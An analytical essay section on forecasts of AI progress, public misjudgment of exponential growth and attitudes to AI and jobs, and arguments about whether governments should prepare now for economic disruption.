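In LEAP's spring survey, respondents predicted the length of the software tasks AI would be able to complete by the end of 2026. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. The panel's median forecasts for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time were between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

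The same experts expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2030. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of task AI can handle was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that pace, it would grow from three hours to eight in about six months, or by the end of 2026. The experts' forecast implies that they expected this growth to slow sharply, and it needs a reason for the slowdown.

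Kokotajlo's small group, the AI Futures Project, publishes some of the earliest dates for advanced AI and has revised its forecasts in both directions. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous model had. Progress then sped up, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

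Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed AI 2027 predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Although the scenario predicted progress a third to a half faster than what happened, it was much closer than the forecasts most experts made at the time.

In November 2026 the group moved its dates again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.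 Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a date that moves by a year or more within three months cannot be accurate to the year. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate. At the lower end, the case for 2027 would be much weaker. The group wants companies to pause or slow the development of frontier AI, and said it had published quickly because the matter was urgent. The forecast may still be right, but it has had little outside checking.

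Like Frey and Osborne, Lifland and colleagues are predicting what AI could do. Even if they are right about 2027, firms would still have to adopt the systems. We can at least check their forecast soon, while the economists' figures for 2050 can't be checked for another quarter of a century.

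## Experiments and surveys: why people attend to near effects

Forecasts help a society prepare only if people act on them. One popular explanation for why they might not is that people misjudge technology's long-term effects. Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, condensed this idea into Amara's law, which holds that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

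### A proverb without a test

Nobody seems sure when Amara first said it. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the wording to 1978, while Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, reports that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was already circulating in 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider called it "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Bill Gates published a version in 1996 that compared two years with ten, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023).

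Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives economic reasons why people overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run effects. Engineers expect quick results because they overlook friction, such as purchasing rules, staff training and users' settled habits. VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays, succeeded only after learning that dentists wanted coloured overlays to show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. People underestimate the long run because thousands of firms experiment at once and nobody can foresee how the results will combine. Streaming had reorganised the whole music industry two decades after record companies fought the file-sharing service Napster in court, though an observer at the time of the case might have concluded that digital music had been overrated.

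Electric motors fit the law too, but all these examples come from technologies that succeeded. A technology that fails has no large long-run effect for anyone to underestimate. In the 1960s many people expected supersonic airliners to become ordinary, but Concorde, the only one to fly passengers for long, retired in 2003 without a successor. The law also doesn't specify how long the short run lasts, so its defenders can fit it to almost any history.

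Amara's law seems to rest on selected examples. A fair test would start from forecasts made before anyone knew which technologies would succeed. The closest evidence is mixed. In Fye's comparison of technology forecasts, predicted dates were about as likely to be too early as too late. Recent forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do within three years, whereas the law predicts that people overestimate short-term effects. Most of them were right, however, that AI would not yet do much to employment.

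### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is a better-tested reason to expect people to underestimate the long run. It is the tendency to guess too low when something grows by a constant percentage. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a dissertation on how people judge progress in AI, illustrates the bias with a disease that one person has on the first day and whose cases double every day. On day 27, about 67 million people have it, less than 1% of the world's population. Seven more doublings multiply that by 128, so everyone has it by day 34.

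Even people who know about exponential growth bias find the numbers hard to grasp. A University of Kansas press release on Meikle's later work, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, presents a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. It gives the penny's final value as "more than 184 billion dollars", but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

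Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the founding experiments on how people judge exponential growth in 1975. They showed people a short series of rising numbers, such as yearly readings of a pollution index, and asked them to extend it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Using graphs or explaining exponential growth beforehand did not eliminate the error.

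In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found the same weakness in American surveys that asked people what interest rate a given set of loan repayments implied. Someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year pays $1,200 in total, so the rate looks like 20%. But the debt shrinks each month, so the true annual rate is about 35%. Most people guessed too low, and households that made larger errors tended to borrow more and save less, though a household's general skill with money might explain part of that link.

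The strongest evidence that the bias affects public policy comes from the coronavirus pandemic. In late March 2020, as cases were multiplying in the United States, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies and found that Americans pictured the outbreak as growing by a similar number of cases each day. Participants who were told how to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more willing to support social distancing.

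The coronavirus suited this remedy unusually well. Anyone could look up case numbers, the growth rate was steady over those weeks, and governments had a measure ready that would slow the spread. Someone who corrects their arithmetic about AI still has to decide which quantity is growing, whether it will keep growing, and what a government should do about it.

### Guessing at AI's progress

*Unaware and Unaccepting*, a 2024 article by Nathan Meikle of the University of Kansas and Bryan Bonner of the University of Utah, applies the idea to AI. They ran two experiments with several hundred Americans and concluded that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that they also reject the unwelcome consequences of rapid progress, even when they chose the growth rate themselves. Meikle's dissertation tested the same two ideas in six studies, each with 213 to 909 people recruited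 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

In one of them, 455 people imagined putting one dollar in a bank and guessed, without a calculator, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years. Meikle gave each person one of six growth rates:

| Yearly growth | Correct amount after 20 years | Guessed too low for 20 years | Guessed too low for 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
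| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 80% | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | 95% |

At a 10% annual rate, the median participant missed the 20-year answer by $3.73, exactly the error someone would make by adding ten cents a year and reaching $3. At 100%, the median error was $1.03 million, nearly the whole correct amount. At the two fastest rates, 250% and 500%, almost everyone guessed too low.

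The participants' doubts about technology could not matter here, because Meikle told them the growth rate and the question had a right answer. The experiment shows that people's intuition fails when growth is fast, but not that intuition shapes their opinions about AI, since anyone who cares about the answer can use a calculator.

Meikle's direct test on AI is less convincing, because people who had not heard about a recent result could answer wrongly without misjudging any curve. In September 2017 he asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various things, or whether they already could. The median answer for beating a professional poker player was 2020, although a program had done it earlier in 2017. The median for identifying types of cancer was 2030, although Meikle counted that as done in 2016. Between 5% and 15% of respondents said computers would never do things that computers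 had already done.

The median participant expected computers to match human programmers in 2030, and 15% said never, so most participants were too cautious about software. Meikle also thought the public would be surprised by how soon self-driving cars took over the roads. He had asked Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, when such cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in America. Russell, who described himself as more pessimistic than most experts, said probably not until 2025 or 2030. Driverless cars still cover a tiny share of those miles in late 2026, so the sceptical public was closer to the truth than the experts on this question.

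### Does the public think advanced AI is far off?

If growth bias made people treat advanced AI as distant, the public should expect it later than experts do. Meikle predicted this but found the opposite when he put questions from two expert surveys to 388 members of the public. The public's median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a 90% chance, the dates were 2055 and 2075. The public also gave a date ten years earlier than the experts for a 50% chance that a computer could pass for human in an hour's typed conversation.

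*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports an even earlier date, with the American public's median forecast putting AGI only two years away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, however, the public expected slower progress than specialists did. The public's median forecast for when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person eight hours was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Such tasks are a narrower and more measurable goal than AGI, so people who expect AGI first probably don't have a consistent view of AI progress.

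A Swedish survey is more informative because it let people answer "never". Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, report answers that 1,026 adults gave between June and October 2024. The table groups their time periods:

| Expected result of AI | Within 10 years | 11 to 20 years | More than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
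| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| AI does all jobs as well as people | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

Very few Swedes expected mass unemployment in the distant future. Most thought it would never happen, and about two-thirds of the rest expected it within ten years. Making the future feel closer would do little to change the minds of people who say "never", because they would first have to believe that mass unemployment was possible.

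The answers are also not firmly held, or at least are sensitive to wording. More Swedes expected a superintelligence beyond human control (34%) than AI that could do every job as well as people (28%), even though such a superintelligence could presumably do most jobs. Some respondents may have thought of priests or footballers when they read "all types of jobs". Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

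### Conclusions that people don't want

Meikle's other explanation is *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to reach the conclusion one would prefer. He tested it on 802 people. Each participant first chose how much more intelligent people were than computers, or the reverse, and then how fast computers were improving each year. Meikle calculated what those two answers implied for fifty years later and asked the participant to rate their agreement from 1 to 7. For example, a participant who said that people were a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than people.

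For half of the participants, Meikle replaced "human" with "chimpanzee" throughout. The growth was equally steep, but few people mind if a computer overtakes a chimpanzee. Agreement averaged 4.29 when computers overtook people and 4.54 when they overtook chimpanzees. Among the 318 participants who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 for people and 4.89 for chimpanzees.

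The gap suggests that people do resist the idea of being overtaken, but it is too small to call the result "rejection". Four is the middle of the scale, so even the participants who read about people being overtaken agreed slightly on average. Resistance can also be reasonable, because when a seemingly harmless assumption leads to an astonishing conclusion, a sensible person may decide that the assumption was wrong. "600,000 times more intelligent" has no clear meaning, and participants had to pick their growth rate from a list of five. They may also have found the chimpanzee version easier to believe because computers already do many things that chimpanzees can't.

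Two further experiments varied how pleasant the predicted outcome was. In one, 639 people rated their agreement with statements such as "by 2060 machines will be able to do most tasks people do today." Agreement averaged 4.16 for the bare statements, 4.15 for statements that added a benefit, such as the freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 for statements that added a harm, such as mass unemployment. In the other, with 909 people, Meikle also varied how fast the machines advanced. Across all speeds, agreement averaged 4.09 for a future in which machines helped people in essentially all jobs and brought prosperity, and 3.48 for one in which they replaced people and brought poverty.

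These differences are about twice the overall gap in the chimpanzee experiment, and close to the gap among its participants who chose fast growth, but they are harder to interpret. Someone might expect machines to do most tasks without causing mass unemployment because of wishful thinking, or because past automation never led to lasting mass unemployment.

The experiment with 909 people also gives a rough idea of how little dates matter. Some participants read that machines would take on 50,000 more jobs a year and finish in 4516. Others read that the number would rise by 50% a year and the machines would finish by 2055. Average agreement was 3.99 with the first statement and 3.63 with the second, a difference of about a third of a point for dates 2,461 years apart.

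### Telling people a date

Psychologists who study *construal level theory* hold that people picture near events in concrete detail and distant ones in the abstract. If so, people who expect advanced AI sooner should worry more and be more willing to support action. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that experts expected transformative AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions, and gave each group a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group got no forecast.

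Forecasts with shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job losses, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that didn't, but their views on policy were the same.

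UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the group that read the date 2060 became significantly more worried about losing work. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than an imminent date. The result could also be luck, since comparing three groups with a control at the usual 5% threshold carries up to about a 14% chance of at least one false positive.

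With roughly 600 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference as small as about a sixth of a standard deviation. It therefore rules out a large change in public opinion from a nearer date alone. But it didn't measure whether people believed the date, which matters most for interpreting the result. Participants who read in March 2024 that AI would replace workers across the professions in 2026 had good reason to doubt it, and the forecast proved wrong, since American employment was still growing late in 2026.

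Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in a larger, preregistered experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, or no statement.

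Among people who read none of the statements, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised the demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. None of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition on the subject, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them about 3 points less willing. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

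The public therefore doesn't need much convincing that AI threatens jobs, but few people do anything about it. About 43% of participants said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did. Some of that drop is due to inconvenience, since the link came at the very end of the survey. But stating concern takes little effort, so a survey that measures only concern will make the public look more engaged than it is.

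Knowledge was also low. Only 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, even though respondents could earn money for a correct answer. Battiston and colleagues think politicians avoid the subject partly because nobody knows yet who will win or lose in the long term.

### Other people's jobs

People worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In Economist/YouGov polling, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. In Gallup's 2026 polling, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, according to Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. None of the statements in Battiston's experiment significantly changed people's estimates of their chance of losing their own job to automation or AI within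 five years.

Simple arithmetic can produce that gap without any self-deception. Suppose everyone thinks AI will remove one job in ten. If a pollster asks whether AI will reduce the number of jobs, everyone says yes. If the pollster asks whether they expect to lose their own job, everyone can say no, because each of them has a 90% chance of keeping it. To find a bias, a pollster would have to ask for numbers, then compare people's average estimate of their own risk with the average share of jobs they expect to disappear. If people expected 10% of jobs to disappear but put their own risk at 3% on average, then by their own forecast they would, as a group, be too optimistic about themselves.

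Some people who worry least about themselves may also be right. AI has so far reduced hiring mostly among beginners in office work, so an experienced nurse can reasonably expect the losses to fall on others. But TechRadar reports that 55% of people in families earning $50,000 or less were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace their jobs. Many low-paid jobs, such as cleaning and care work, are among the least exposed to language models, so these worries may reflect how hard it would be to survive a job loss more than how likely one is.

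### Rising concern in 2026

Americans became more worried during 2026. Gallup's 27% was seven points higher than a year earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August, and that concern was rising among young adults in particular. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports a sharp rise in the share of adults who were very concerned that people who want work can't find it, based on a survey of 5,062 adults around the start of October.

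In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, Americans' feelings about AI scored 42 out of 100, where scores below 50 are negative. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. That resembles the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress, in which output grows faster and fewer people work. Concern also differed by party. In September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

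Much of the new concern is about things people can already see. Park's *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (2026) attributes a rise in worry about AI's effects on education and the environment to young adults, whose hiring in exposed jobs has fallen. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most. SciTechDaily reports that a University of Zurich study of more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States found much more concern about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about threats to humanity's survival. These polls cannot separate the effects of people's experience from those of the news they read, since both changed during the year.

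Distant dangers hardly affect people's priorities, even when people say they believe in them. The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name AI.

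That combination is hard to defend if those voters meant what they said, but they may not have. A respondent can call extinction "likely" to express unease. Some may also have read the question about issues as asking what the government should fix this year, and named the price of food because they knew what they wanted done about it.

### Telling bias from reasonable doubt

Ignoring a distant forecast is reasonable if such forecasts are usually wrong, or if knowing the truth would not change what anybody does. Both conditions hold for many people some of the time. Warnings of mass unemployment have a poor record, and a 50-year-old office worker does not need to prepare for AI taking the job in 2060. A government has less excuse than a voter for not looking ahead, because it can build the institutions that a large change would require and one person cannot.

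Extending a curve can also be a mistake, because many curves flatten. In Meikle's example, the disease would not really infect everyone by day 34, since infected people would increasingly meet others who had already had it. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year for ever with one that starts out the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000:

| Years | Doubles for ever | Slows toward a ceiling of 1,000 |
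|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year is almost identical to one that starts the same way but levels off near 1,000, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. Someone who then guessed 1,000 for year 15 would be too low by a factor of 33 if the doubling continued, and nearly right if growth leveled off. Computer chips have already gone through such a slowdown, but AI's abilities have not flattened so far. AI's effect on jobs and output follows a different curve, which has barely begun to rise.

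An experiment can therefore identify a bias only if the right answer is known, or if the groups differ in something that should not affect a reasonable person's answer. The bank questions meet the first condition, so exponential growth bias is as well established as anything in this literature. The coronavirus studies come close to meeting it, because daily counts showed how fast cases were growing. Meikle's chimpanzee experiment nearly meets the second condition, and it found a small effect. Asking people about a pleasant or an unpleasant future does not meet the second condition, because one may be more probable than the other. Menon and Zhang's dates could not have met either condition, because forecasts for 2026 and 2060 deserve different levels of confidence.

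Surveys that ask people when they expect something to happen can show bias only after the predicted dates have passed. So far, the public's predictions have been too late for software and roughly right for cars and mass unemployment.

The coronavirus studies suggest a way to test this explanation for AI. Researchers could teach half of a large sample how steady doubling works, using a measured quantity such as the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and pay everyone for accurate forecasts a year ahead. If the lesson made forecasts more accurate and also raised support for preparing, growth bias would be part of why people neglect AI's long-run effects. If forecasts improved but views on policy did not change, people would have other reasons, perhaps doubt that faster software will put them out of work or that any government would know what to do about it.

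## Arguments for and against preparing now

A government can prepare for an economic upheaval without expecting one, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The case for preparing now rests on four premises:

1. An upheaval is likely enough to matter.
2. The stakes are large.
3. Institutions have long lead times, so a government that waits for proof may have nothing ready.
4. People can take some useful steps before they know the details.

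Korinek, an organiser of "We Must Act Now", argues mainly that institutions take time to build. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, he said that nobody can improvise them in the middle of a transformation, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Agrawal, another organiser, added that AI could raise living standards everywhere or severely concentrate wealth, depending on how people redesign their political and economic systems.

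MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the fullest case for preparing now. They expect AI that can do researchers' work to produce about a century of technical progress in a decade. To illustrate, they ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, while people think, negotiate and hold elections at their usual speed. The Manhattan Project would have dropped an atomic bomb three months after it started, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Few economists expect anything so extreme, but the mismatch between fast technology and slow institutions would also cause trouble at lower speeds.

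### How likely is likely enough?

Andrew McAfee expects AI to transform the economy, but not by 2030. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he points to rising numbers of software job ads, rising median incomes, and faster job growth at firms that adopt AI than at firms that don't. Smith goes further and suggests that today's AI may already complement workers well, in which case the best economic policy is to do nothing. He thinks security threats do require action, however.

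Like the calm employment totals, this evidence lowers the chance of an upheaval only slightly, and other evidence raises it. Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the acceleration around the start of 2026 had surprised him. He still thinks it unrealistic that AI will do half of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, but he said it could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. Guggenheim summarises this as 10% job displacement, but Acemoglu was describing what AI could do, and employers may not hand over that much work to it.

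Preparing for an event can make sense even when it is unlikely. A house has well under a 1% chance of catching fire in a given year, but owners insure it because the premium is small and the loss would ruin them. Economists gave very rapid AI progress a much higher chance, 14%, though they did not expect it to ruin most people. Whether 14% is enough to justify a measure depends on the measure's expense and drawbacks and on how much harm it would prevent. By that standard, a better unemployment system might be justified even if a ban on some kinds of AI might not be.

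### Large stakes, uncertain influence

The potential gains from AI are also large, and a clumsy attempt to avoid the harm could forfeit some of them. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote that he was glad no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it (Axios). His objection applies to measures that slow or redirect AI, but not to benefits for people who lose their jobs, which wouldn't delay any invention.

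Garfinkel (2018) argued in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, that working on AI is not necessarily a good way to influence the future, even though AI will probably be among the most transformative technologies. He was speaking to effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them had reasoned that AI must be a good thing to work on because it would change the world enormously. He asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well in a way that would still matter today, and could not think of much. A person has *leverage* only if the outcome is not already settled, their actions could change it, and the change would last.

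Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, argues more generally that the distant future should seldom decide what we do now. He gives three reasons:

- The effects of most actions fade. Fifty years after the bombing of cities in Japan and Vietnam, researchers could find no remaining effect on their population, poverty or consumption, as the Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper explains.
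- We often can't tell whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad.
- We may never think of the option that would be best in the long run.

Thorstad allows exceptions, such as the search for large asteroids that might hit the Earth. The American government spent $70 million on this search from the 1990s, and about 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre have now been mapped. Astronomers knew what the danger was and how to look for it, and extinction would have been permanent. An economic upheaval caused by AI might also be permanent, but nobody knows what form it would take or how to look for it.

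Both objections are strong against the argument that AI's effects over many centuries should put it ahead of other causes. They are much weaker against preparing for lost jobs, where the aim is to help people over the next few decades. The Englishman of 1780 could not have done much for the people of 2018. But Parliament could have helped the handloom weavers by letting them bargain together or paying them while they looked for other work, and this would have been just as valuable to their families if the benefit had vanished by 1900.

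Garfinkel himself favoured more work on AI. He knew of no cause that was sure to improve the distant future, so he thought a few plausible ways of doing so were enough to rank AI safety and governance above most alternatives. He also estimated that fewer than a hundred people worked on those problems with the very long term in mind, so one more could make a real difference. This second argument has weakened as the field has grown.

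### How long institutions take

McAfee mainly objects to what he calls *upstream governance*, building controls before anyone knows what harm they are supposed to prevent. He argues that the harms may turn out small, existing institutions may be able to cope, and some interventions will be mistakes. He cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models, and wonders how many signatories still think the pause would have been a good idea. He rewrote "We Must Act Now" to call for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" instead of guardrails and steering.

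One reader who replied under McAfee's essay thought he was assuming that institutions could catch up with a technology that moves faster than they can understand it or pass laws about it. Another pointed out that the federal government had done nothing about social media's harm to children after more than a decade. The House of Representatives did pass a group of children's safety bills in June 2026, but Guggenheim reports that they conflicted with what leading senators wanted.

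The coronavirus pandemic gives evidence for both sides. It showed that a government can authorise money quickly but can't quickly build the systems to pay it out well. In March 2020 Congress took only weeks to add $600 a week to unemployment benefits. But lawmakers chose a flat sum largely because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. Some people therefore received more than they had earned at work, while others waited weeks or months for any payment.

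McAfee's proposal therefore also requires preparation, since a state that wants to respond quickly has to replace its computers and train its staff before the emergency. He and Korinek agree more than their open disagreement suggests, but they differ on whether governments should also try to influence which AI systems companies build.

Gradual change would leave more time to prepare. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel argues that when change is smooth, people see problems in minor forms first and can put some institutions in place. He uses climate change as an example. Knowing how fast the climate is warming has been far better than waking up one day to a different one, but governments have still not done enough in response to that warning.

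MacAskill and Moorhouse would put off work that AI may soon do much better and start now on work where delay closes off an option. If AI is about to become much better at discovering drugs, for example, extra money spent now on searching for them by hand will soon hardly matter. But treaties take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn, and a politician or chief executive who takes office just before the critical period may stay for years.

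Some bargains are also easier to make before anyone knows who will win. Two countries racing to build advanced AI might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting wealth and power to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. Similarly, a tax on very large future profits from AI costs companies little while they don't know whether they will earn them, but those that do earn them will fight it. If AI reduces workers' bargaining power, as some economic models predict, workers are better able to negotiate a share now than they will be later.

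However, early bargains are hard to enforce. The winner of the race could break the agreement, and a legislature can repeal a tax. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it is very difficult to make such promises credible.

### Planning before the details are known

Smith refused to sign partly because the statement named no policy. He expected the organisers to publish specific proposals later, and thought people would associate the original signatories with those proposals. He saw one likely proposal in the closing words about steering AI to complement people, a central idea of Acemoglu and Johnson's book *Power and Progress*.

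Smith thinks steering AI is close to impossible. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of the steam engine, so he could not have known whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. The more uses a technology has, the harder its effect on jobs is to predict. AI's inventors have also predicted its effects on jobs badly, as Geoffrey Hinton did with radiologists. Smith expects that a panel of experts choosing which kinds of AI to encourage would reward and punish more or less at random.

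Acemoglu's reasons for signing confirm part of what Smith suspected. In a comment that Smith quotes, Acemoglu said that he had helped revise the text and could not have signed the first version. The ending about steering mattered most to him. He believes that the industry's pursuit of AGI is an agenda for displacing people "in all but name", and that companies will keep following it unless somebody redirects them. At an event described by MIT Sloan, he called the ambition to build AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI".

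To steer toward AI that is good for workers, someone has to be able to recognise it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, sort new technologies into five categories:

- those that make workers more productive
- those that make machines more productive
- those that automate tasks
- those that let less expert people do experts' work
- those that create new tasks

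They regard only the last as clearly good for workers, because it creates demand for new kinds of expertise. Technology that spreads existing expertise can help some workers and hurt others. For example, software that let nurses make some diagnoses might raise nurses' pay and reduce doctors'. The economist Joshua Gans replies in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he shares the goal but still doesn't know what pro-worker AI is, and doubts that anybody does.

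Smith and Gans make the stronger argument about picking inventions. Automation first helped bank tellers and later hurt them, so even a correct judgment about an invention's effect on workers can become outdated. But governments can influence the direction of technology without judging each invention. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but not on a software subscription that replaces the worker. A government could reduce that difference without predicting which software will replace which workers, though this would not specifically promote new tasks.

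Narayanan and Kapoor object to detailed plans for a very different future. In AI as Normal Technology, they write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They find AI's social effects harder to foresee than its abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was very accurate about the technology, but he has conceded that its social predictions were mostly wrong. Few people expected AI companions to become so common, and the election manipulation that many had feared did not happen.

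They conclude that governments should build resilience, the ability to cope with whatever harm appears, instead of trying to foresee or prevent all of it. This is a good argument against a detailed plan for the economy of 2045 but a poor one against preparing at all, and they don't use it that way. A person who loses an income needs money and a route to other work whether the cause is a power loom, an automatic telephone exchange or an AI agent, so governments can prepare to provide both without predicting the technology.

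### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

Technologies become harder to control because people adapt to them. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, firms train staff around the new system, customers come to rely on it, and companies that profit from it lobby to keep it. A city that wanted fewer cars in 1905 could have laid out its streets differently, but by 1955 it would have had to rebuild its suburbs. AI may become similarly hard to control once offices have dismissed the people who knew how to do the work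 without it.

Smith stresses the first half of the dilemma, early ignorance, and Korinek stresses the second, later loss of control. Collingridge thought people could still act. He advised them to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct cheaply, keep several options available, and avoid relying on a few very large, specialised installations. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than these remedies.

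Applied to AI, Collingridge's advice favours reversible steps. A welfare office that uses AI to assess claims could keep enough trained staff to take the work back, and sign a contract that lets it change supplier. A legislature could give a new AI rule an expiry date. Keeping spare staff and suppliers costs money even when nothing goes wrong, and these precautions don't help against an irreversible change. Collingridge also wrote about technologies that spread over decades. If AI transformed the economy in a few years, people might not discover their mistakes in time to correct them.

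### Do distant scenarios distract from present harms?

Some critics think that preparing for a dramatic future takes attention from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The critics mostly had in mind warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, but they could say the same about predictions of mass unemployment. People who have already lost work to AI or been rejected by a biased hiring system need help now.

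*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint that existential risk distracts from present harms into steps and questions each one. For example, critics suggest that talk of catastrophe feeds excitement about AI and attracts investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible, especially when executives talk only about abstract future systems and play down present harms.

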